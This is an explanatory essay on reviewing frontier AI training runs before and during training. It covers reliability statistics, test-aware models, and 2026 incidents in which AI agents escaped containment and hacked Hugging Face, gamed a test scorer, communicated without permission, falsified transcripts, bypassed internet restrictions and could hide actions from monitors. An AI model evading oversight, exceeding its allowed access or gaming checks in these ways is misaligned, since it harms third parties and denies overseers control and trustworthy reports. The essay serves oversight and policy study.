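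These limits also don't depend on the benefits. That matters little when one airliner does much the same job as another, because the benefit is roughly fixed while the possible loss varies, and the simple formula already requires more confidence for a larger loss. But a more dangerous AI model may also be much more useful, so aviation and nuclear power are weaker precedents for AI.

The British draft's principle on evidence is a better precedent. It says that the higher the risk, the more rigorously the operator should demonstrate safety, and that when the risk is uncertain, a high hazard is enough to require a rigorous demonstration. Two developers could both put the chance of success at 99.9%, one after years of careful study and the other after a short meeting. The formula would give the same result for both, but only the first would have done enough under the British principle. The letter's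 requirement that confidence be "well justified" is closer to this principle than to the formula.

### What high confidence costs in evidence

Suppose testers run a model through n separate trials and it fails none. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

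To bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. To bound it at 1 in a billion, they need about 3 billion trials without a failure.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be a poor result, because it applies to each use. If people use the model a billion times a day, it could fail a million times a day. If a single failure would be catastrophic, and the developer wants a 99.9% chance of none in a billion uses, the failure rate must be below one in a trillion. Showing this through testing would take about 3 trillion trials without a failure.

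A developer could instead count whole systems and point out that none of its earlier models caused a catastrophe. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a formula for this kind of record. If you know nothing beforehand about a method's success rate, and it has worked all n times, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. To reach the 99.9% required when the loss is 999 times the benefit, the developer would need 998 successes. The formula also applies only if the next system is like the previous ones, and a more capable model is different from them.

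Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for running time. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and you have no other evidence, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000. For a 50:50 chance of another billion hours, you would have to watch a billion hours of flawless operation, which is more than 100,000 years. Strong evidence from elsewhere can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median of a million hours before failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts.

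Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because testers usually find the frequent faults first. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can also introduce a new fault.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

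They allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. This exception might help AI developers, since they can run many copies of a model, and the situations in which it could cause a catastrophe may be rare. But the testers would have to know what those situations are, build realistic versions of them and judge each answer correctly, which can take much longer than producing the answer.

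Developers could also combine several safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together once in a million times if their failures were independent. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability less than independent failures would have allowed. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder for every version. An AI monitor with the same blind spots as the model it watches would have this problem too.

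Very reliable software can exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but their operators could prove this only after years of use. Regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence before a system goes into use. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

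Judgements about aircraft safety rest on tests and on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system. Well-understood theory, simple designs and small changes to trusted earlier products can add confidence. AI developers have much less of this kind of evidence to put in a safety case.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in tests as it would in real use. With ordinary software, this assumption can fail by accident, when testers choose the wrong inputs. It might fail systematically if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. Similarly, drivers slow down for speed cameras they know about, so police learn little from the readings about speeds on the rest of the road.

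Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

That is still optimistic, because it assumes that the remaining tests resemble the dangerous situations. A model might misbehave only when it detects clear signs that it isn't being tested. A safe model and a dangerous one would then both produce a perfect record. A reviewer who initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5% should keep that estimate after 3,000 clean trials, or even 3 million. Testers would instead need situations that the model can't distinguish from real use, or another kind of evidence, such as evidence that controls would prevent the harm even if the model attempted it.

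### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is a billion times the benefit, the formula permits a failure probability of only about one in a billion. Critics can object that this would justify blocking anything, because someone can always invent a story in which a spreadsheet update ends the world, and no realistic number of tests could push the probability low enough. The problem is worse under the logarithmic model, where any chance of total ruin, however small, would outweigh every possible benefit because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

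The objection is a good reason to reject unlimited losses and to ask for evidence before counting a catastrophe at all. Sunstein's point that doing nothing is also risky applies here, because without the spreadsheet update, somebody might miss the data that would have stopped a pandemic. If there is no evidence for either story, the developer has no reason to base its decision on one of them and can go back to the outcomes it knows something about.

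Regulators already limit how far they pursue small risks. British inspectors should stop asking a nuclear site for improvements when a credible estimate puts any given person's yearly risk of being killed in an accident there below one in a million. The FAA makes an exception to its rule on single failures when a failure is so physically implausible that the agency doesn't expect it ever to happen.

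A developer of a small model can make the same kind of argument by showing that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, and that people have used many similar models without one. That takes a few tests and a comparison, not 3 trillion trials, so requiring confidence in proportion to potential effects needn't block ordinary software.

A developer's argument that a model is safe gets harder to make as models get more powerful, because the developer can no longer say that the model lacks the relevant abilities and has fewer similar models to compare it with. The chance of catastrophe may still be tiny, but nobody has shown that it is. Supporters of proportional confidence should admit that requiring developers to show an extremely low probability of catastrophe by testing alone would amount to a ban.

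## Why review before training and not only before release

A developer that accepts the confidence standard could still argue for applying it just before release, when reviewers have a finished model to test. The case for an earlier review has three premises:

1. A model can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. A review at release comes too late to prevent that harm.
3. Money already spent on training makes people less willing to reject the model.

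A review can't prevent harm that has already happened. The case for reviewing before training depends on how much harm can happen before release, and on how strongly past spending affects the decision to release. A check at the end of training would be early enough to prevent harm that occurs between training and release, so only harm during training directly supports a review before training.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

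A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A thief who copies these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers save copies throughout training, so a thief can steal a model before its training ends.

Employees can also misuse a model, and they may be able to do more with it than customers can. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI staff can give models in internal use access to the wider internet and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can be dangerous before release. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards once a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

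Developers also use their models to build the next ones. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, AI agents (models that plan and take actions on a computer over many steps) at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of research effort for every workday of human labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A model that writes faulty code or weak safety tests for its successor could pass on problems before any customer has used either model.

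A check at the end of training would still come before most insider misuse and most work on a successor, but it would come too late to prevent unsafe actions by the model or theft during the run.

### Incidents during evaluation

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need at release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company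 disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI to form an independent view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

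OpenAI named four contributing patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

The independent findings are limited because the investigators looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

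The attack is strong evidence against relying on a review at release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so such a review would not have covered it. The test was also the kind that release reviewers need. If they ask for more thorough tests of dangerous abilities and the developer runs them without adequate containment, the review creates some of the risk.

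Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. If each case came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000, which a developer testing on this scale can't ignore. According to KTVU, Google and Meta later reported break-ins by their own models during security tests.

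In all these cases, though, a model already existed to test, so a review between training and high-risk testing could have examined the containment in time.

### Incidents during training

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before the July test. In May and June, the company began training several research models with reinforcement learning. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for help, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission, and on 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to an internal software service. Heavy agent activity caused an outage of that service on 4 July.

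One of the models from these runs later led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI went back over a training run that contributed to that model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common as the run went on. Training had also reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to cheat in the July test. If so, part of the cause was in place before the test started.

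An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The evidence about this period comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents in training.

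The clearest case of a control failing during training came on 20 September. An agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to answer a research question using only a stored copy of the web, but it got around the restriction and sent a public chatbot at least 18 questions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

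OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the access, but OpenAI did not stop it promptly. The company abandoned that model and paused work on its most capable ones. These findings also come from OpenAI itself.

The case for pre-training review depends on models being able to get past their developer's controls during training, and the incidents show that they can. But the known harm during training was small, consisting of an outage inside OpenAI and some questions to a chatbot. The larger harm came during evaluation. The argument therefore also assumes that a more capable model could do during training what the July agents did during evaluation. That seems reasonable, since the two settings shared infrastructure and the July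 agents used habits they had probably picked up in training.

All these incidents also happened in or after reinforcement learning, when models have tools and take actions. In pre-training, a model only predicts text, so it can't attack anyone's server, though someone could still steal it. So the 2026 record is much better evidence for a check before reinforcement learning with tools than for a check before pre-training.

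### Money already spent

The case for review before training is partly financial. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and its developer expects to earn $3 billion by releasing it. The developer also expects to lose some amount, D, through lawsuits and lost customers if the model does harm. Before training, the project is worth starting only if D is below $2 billion. After training, the $1 billion has already been spent, so release pays as long as D is below $3 billion. If D is $2.5 billion, the developer would not start training the model, but would release it if it had already been trained.

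Everyone in this example reasons soundly. But people often make the mistake of continuing a project to avoid admitting that they wasted money on it, which would make rejection after training even rarer.

A developer that knows reviewers will be more lenient after the money is spent has a reason to spend it first. This is a problem even though the lower bar may be correct for a single model, because rejecting a finished model throws away something valuable and rejecting a plan does not. Reviewers can avoid the problem by applying a fixed limit on risk and ignoring costs, but a company's board or a government will find this difficult when billions are at stake.

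OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that a developer won't necessarily release a model just because it has paid to train it. OpenAI gave up on the model from the September incident, and it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to KTVU. Both decisions followed a summer of embarrassing incidents and intense public attention, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do in a year without either.

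### What a developer can forecast

Reviewers cannot test a model before it is trained. This is the most serious difficulty for any pre-training review, because much of the evidence in AI safety comes from tests. How serious it is depends on how much anyone can predict about a model before training it.

Developers can predict one quantity well. They train a series of small models and fit a curve called a scaling law to the results. A common form is

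L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the small models.

In the following invented example, a developer has trained the first three models and wants to forecast the rest. Perplexity is another way to express prediction error, equal to e^L. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations.

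| Training compute | Status | Prediction error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | trained | 2.70 | 14.9 |
| 10²² FLOP | trained | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | trained | 2.34 | 10.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | forecast | 2.21 | 9.1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | forecast | 2.11 | 8.2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | forecast | 2.03 | 7.6 |

The error fell by 0.20 with the first tenfold rise in compute and by 0.16, or 80% as much, with the next. If each further tenfold rise brings 80% of the previous improvement, the error approaches a floor of 1.70 (E), and α is about 0.097. The developer can then forecast the error of a model a thousand times larger than any it has trained. OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance this way, including its final prediction error, from models that used no more than a thousandth of the compute.

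In its proposal of 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures for setting common capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). With these forecasts, a developer could often estimate before a run whether pre-training would take a model past such a threshold.

Particular abilities are harder to predict. Prediction error is an average over an enormous amount of text, very little of which concerns, say, breaking into a server. Steady improvement on individual steps can also produce a sudden change in how often a model completes a whole task. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. Someone who ran the weakest of these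 models 100 times would more likely than not see no successes, and might conclude that the ability was far off.

Researchers can predict an ability better by measuring the separate steps of the task. They can also give a small model extra training on the task to see whether the ability is close to appearing. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used the second method on standard language benchmarks. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That helps in deciding when to test next, but it is much less than the thousandfold range of a good scaling law.

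A model's inclinations are even harder to forecast. Scaling laws do not predict whether a model will cheat on its tasks or attack a third party to improve its score. Those tendencies depend heavily on which behaviour the developer rewards in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that they grew within a single run.

Smaller runs can also provide some evidence about how models behave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale, to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The September incident still happened, so a period of smaller-scale work does not guarantee safety.

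### Reviewing preparations and setting stopping conditions

Reviewers can examine much of what they need to before training starts, including the training environment, the monitoring, the security around the weights and the plan for testing. In the September incident, the network restriction had a gap and the automatic stop failed. A reviewer could have looked for both faults beforehand by having an older model or a human security team try to break out of the training environment.

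After that incident, OpenAI recommended something similar in guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It suggested doing a safety analysis, then using saved copies from frontier training runs to attack the containment and find gaps. Passing such a test wouldn't prove that the containment is secure, because an older model might miss a gap that a stronger one would find. But the test would still catch the gaps that models can already exploit.

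Giving every developer the same security rules would not remove the need for review before training. How strong the containment must be depends on how capable the model is likely to become, and someone has to forecast that and check the forecast before the training run.

Reviewers and developers can also agree in advance on what would stop the run. This is easiest before the money is spent. A condition such as "stop if the model reaches the live internet" doesn't require anyone to predict whether that will happen.

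A written condition may not be enough. By August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the affected activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security. The rule applied to reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable models, which presumably included the September run, but that run continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an order, ITHome reported. A reviewer could ask to see this control work before training begins.

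Monitoring deserves the same scepticism. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident and found that its expanded monitoring would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring, so the replay is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar incident.

Models may also become harder to monitor. One of developers' main methods is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", Kahn reported. If monitoring during a training run becomes less reliable, the containment in place at the start has to be stronger.

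### Checks at stages of a run

A review before training can use only forecasts and an inspection of the preparations, while a review at release can examine the finished model but comes late. Reviewers can get some of the advantages of both by returning during the run to test the partly trained model.

Developers already test models during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the typical times for evaluations as during training, before deployment and after deployment, and the policies include conditions for halting development. It does not list evaluation before training, because there is no model to evaluate yet.

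OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency gains in training methods, so a more efficient method brings the next test closer even if the developer buys no more chips.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports closely spaced tests with the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and the assessment argues that another ability could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling of compute would place at least two tests within a fivefold increase and at least one within a threefold increase.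 If tests came only at every fivefold increase, an ability could go from absent to fully developed between tests.

Early checks also reduce the pressure to continue because of money already spent. If a run costs $1 billion and spending is proportional to compute, the developer has spent $125 million at one-eighth of the run, $250 million at a quarter and $500 million at half. Stopping at one-eighth wastes far less than rejecting the finished model. But the half-way check is the last before the run ends, and the most dangerous abilities may appear in the second half. Reviewers could add more checks there or make the half-way check stricter.

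The amount of compute used is a poor guide to when a model's behaviour will change. During reinforcement learning, a new set of tasks or a new tool can alter what a model does while adding little compute. Reviewers would need additional triggers, such as giving the model the ability to run code or a rise in how often it tries to cheat. OpenAI found such a rise in its spring records only after the July attack. A reviewer who had seen the figures during the run would have had a reason to stop it.

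### Training without a single starting point

"Before training" may not refer to a single moment in a modern model's development. A developer can pre-train a base model, put several versions of it through different reinforcement learning runs, choose one, and keep updating it after release. OpenAI refers to "a training run that contributed to" the model behind the July attack, which suggests there was more than one training run.

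If the only review comes before pre-training, a developer could get approval for a base model that looks harmless and add dangerous abilities later. If reviewers look only at large runs, a developer could avoid review by splitting the work into small ones. Ten updates that each raise effective compute by 8% will more than double it, even though each update looks minor on its own.

Reviewers can close most of the loophole by tying reviews to specific events and to the total change since the last review. A developer would need a review before a large pre-training run, before reinforcement learning with tools, and whenever its updates together had doubled effective compute or given the model a substantially new kind of access. Small updates could go ahead under the existing safety case. Buhl and colleagues' definition of development is broad enough to allow this because it includes design, training,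 fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and the addition of safeguards.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The word "continuing" covers a run that is already under way. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer following them would not have to write anything before pre-training, when there is the least evidence about the future model but the plan is easiest to change.

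## What an independent review before training would involve

In 2023 OpenAI wrote of "independent review" before training but did not explain what would make a reviewer independent. A developer could hire a consultant, show her three documents and lock her report in a drawer. Four questions help to tell a review like that from one that deserves outsiders' confidence:

1. Who pays the reviewer?
2. Who chooses the reviewer?
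3. What can the reviewer see, and whom can she question?
4. Who decides what she may publish, and can she stop the training run?

A fee for review is mainly a problem when the company that pays it also chooses the reviewer. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies can't refuse to pay or switch to a more lenient regulator. An evaluator funded by charitable donations takes no money from developers but may depend on them more, because a developer can choose not to invite it back.

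A reviewer who can publish her findings but can't block a training run depends on customers, investors or a government to act on them. Publishing works better for a product on sale than for a training run, because customers can't boycott a model before it exists.

### The steps of a review

No AI developer has publicly gone through a complete outside review before training, but reactor builders and drug companies go through similar reviews. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and resigned in 2026, wants AI safeguards to be more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Under the NRC's traditional two-step procedure, a company needs a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating licence before running it. A drug company has to submit its plans to the Food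 and Drug Administration (FDA) before first giving a new drug to people.

A review of an AI training run would start with a trigger, a rule for which runs need review. The obvious trigger for drugs is the first dose given to a person, but lawmakers would have to set a threshold for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A law could use that threshold to select developers and require reviews at particular stages of their training runs.

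The developer then submits its safety case, along with the compute budget, the planned reinforcement learning tasks, the containment and monitoring design, and the conditions for stopping training. A drug company submits animal test results at the equivalent stage. The closest thing an AI developer has is results from smaller models and the previous generation.

Under the NRC's rules, an applicant for a construction permit can leave some safety questions open if it describes a research programme that should settle them before construction is due to finish. Reviewers of a training run could allow the same. If the developer doesn't yet know whether its monitoring will work on a stronger model, they could let it train up to a stated amount of compute while it finds out.

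Next, outsiders try to break the argument. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to try to break its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A monitoring system exists before the training run it will watch, so the pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults before training starts. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired the faults affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

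Reviewers also need enough time. In 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. As OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team later combined the flaws with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A reviewer with a tight deadline might have stopped after reaching the first conclusion.

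After the challenge, somebody decides whether the training run can go ahead. A drug trial can start if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, provided that a separate ethics board has approved it, whereas a reactor needs the regulator's explicit approval. The confidence standard is closer to the nuclear rule, because an official's failure to reply doesn't mean the developer has shown anything. But an agency could then block a run by doing nothing, which is a realistic worry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law could set a deadline and let the developer go to court if the agency misses it. This would put pressure on the agency without treating its silence as permission.

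Approval for a training run can come with conditions, which might include a ceiling on compute until the next check, no connection to the live internet, and a working stop control. Similarly, in a first drug trial, doctors usually give a few volunteers a low dose and raise it only after checking the results.

Approval also has to be reversible, since the facts may change. The FDA can halt a clinical trial at any point, and the NRC examines a finished nuclear plant before it runs. Reviewers should reopen their review of a training run if, for example, someone finds a flaw in the containment measures.

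Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses drug development to argue against review before training. It points out that laboratories constantly develop compounds that could be dangerous, and that the checks come before those compounds reach the public. The article argues that AI developers should likewise be free to train any model but face strict checks before release.

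The analogy with drug regulation is fair up to a point, because a chemist doesn't need the FDA's permission to make a new molecule. But a new molecule stays in its flask, and AI systems can reach outsiders during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Drug regulators step in when a drug could first hurt someone outside the laboratory, long before it goes on sale. If training can already hurt outsiders, the same reasoning puts the first check before training.

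### OpenAI's internal review

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning give the most detailed account any developer has published of a review before training. The details below come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Once the safety case is ready, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to a group of senior OpenAI leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a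 new security flaw, OpenAI immediately puts into effect a plan for pausing all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

This is internal review, because OpenAI chooses and pays everyone involved. But it provides more access and more power to block a training run than most outside schemes do. The chief scientist can see everything and stop the run, which no visiting evaluator can do.

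Three vetoes also give less protection when the leaders who hold them tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each leader would spot a fatal flaw half the time. At least one of them would then stop the run 87.5% of the time if their judgements were independent, but only 50% of the time if they always agreed. The real figure is probably in between, since all three work for the same company, read the same document and know how a delay would hurt it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

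In November OpenAI described a wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Board members are further from the launch schedule than managers, but they are not outsiders.

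### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer permanently admit outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. He explained in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated safety practices. They would also report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

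On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Organisation | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
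| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence behind the conclusions |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
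| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four, and it can decline to renew the agreements. Goodfire has the most complicated relationship with the companies. OpenAI had discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire turned down the purchase because its managers thought it would be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. That gives it reason to guard its reputation but also to keep its customers happy.

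Apollo has much less access than OpenAI's employees do. It can see code, training data and partly trained models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo can interview. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to each other. She argued that interviews matter because staff can point out what outsiders are missing.

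The terms on publication are mixed. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo or ask for redactions merely because a finding was unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, which produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public, and in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

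OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the four organisations have no power to approve OpenAI's next training run and, according to thezvi, none of them is checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Their findings could still become evidence in a later review.

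### Levels of assurance

An ordinary reader of an evaluator's report can't easily tell how much the evaluator had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they take less for granted, see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. Only auditors at the highest level can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

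Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, roughly the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, which limits how much confidence any review before training could justify. Even good auditors might miss a dangerous part of a developer's plans if the developer wanted to conceal it.

Their rules for independence address the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly one. People would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit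 companies listed on American stock exchanges.

Auditors would check a company's claims and practices, and their conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held. Brundage and colleagues want new reviews after major changes such as releases and serious incidents. A government could also require a satisfactory audit before a large training run starts. The auditors would supply the evidence, but an agency would decide whether to permit the run.

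### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 comes closest to this arrangement. Three of its five principles for legislation concern review. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training new frontier models or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risks unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.

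This goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, where Amodei compared AI models to aircraft that have to pass inspections before they ship. He would now also let a regulator stop a training run.

The three measures depend on one another. Nobody can test an untrained model, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to rely on the company's risk assessment and on tests of earlier models. The embedded evaluators could tell the regulator whether the assessment matched what was happening inside the company, which it could not judge from the document alone.

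Even so, thezvi doubts that the assessments would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He likes the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published so far, which often contain embarrassing admissions. But he doesn't know how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will give the government one version and keep another "for real".

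Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by asking for demonstrations of the safeguards, which are harder to fake than a written report. But demonstrations don't work for claims about a future model's inclinations.

### What the law requires now

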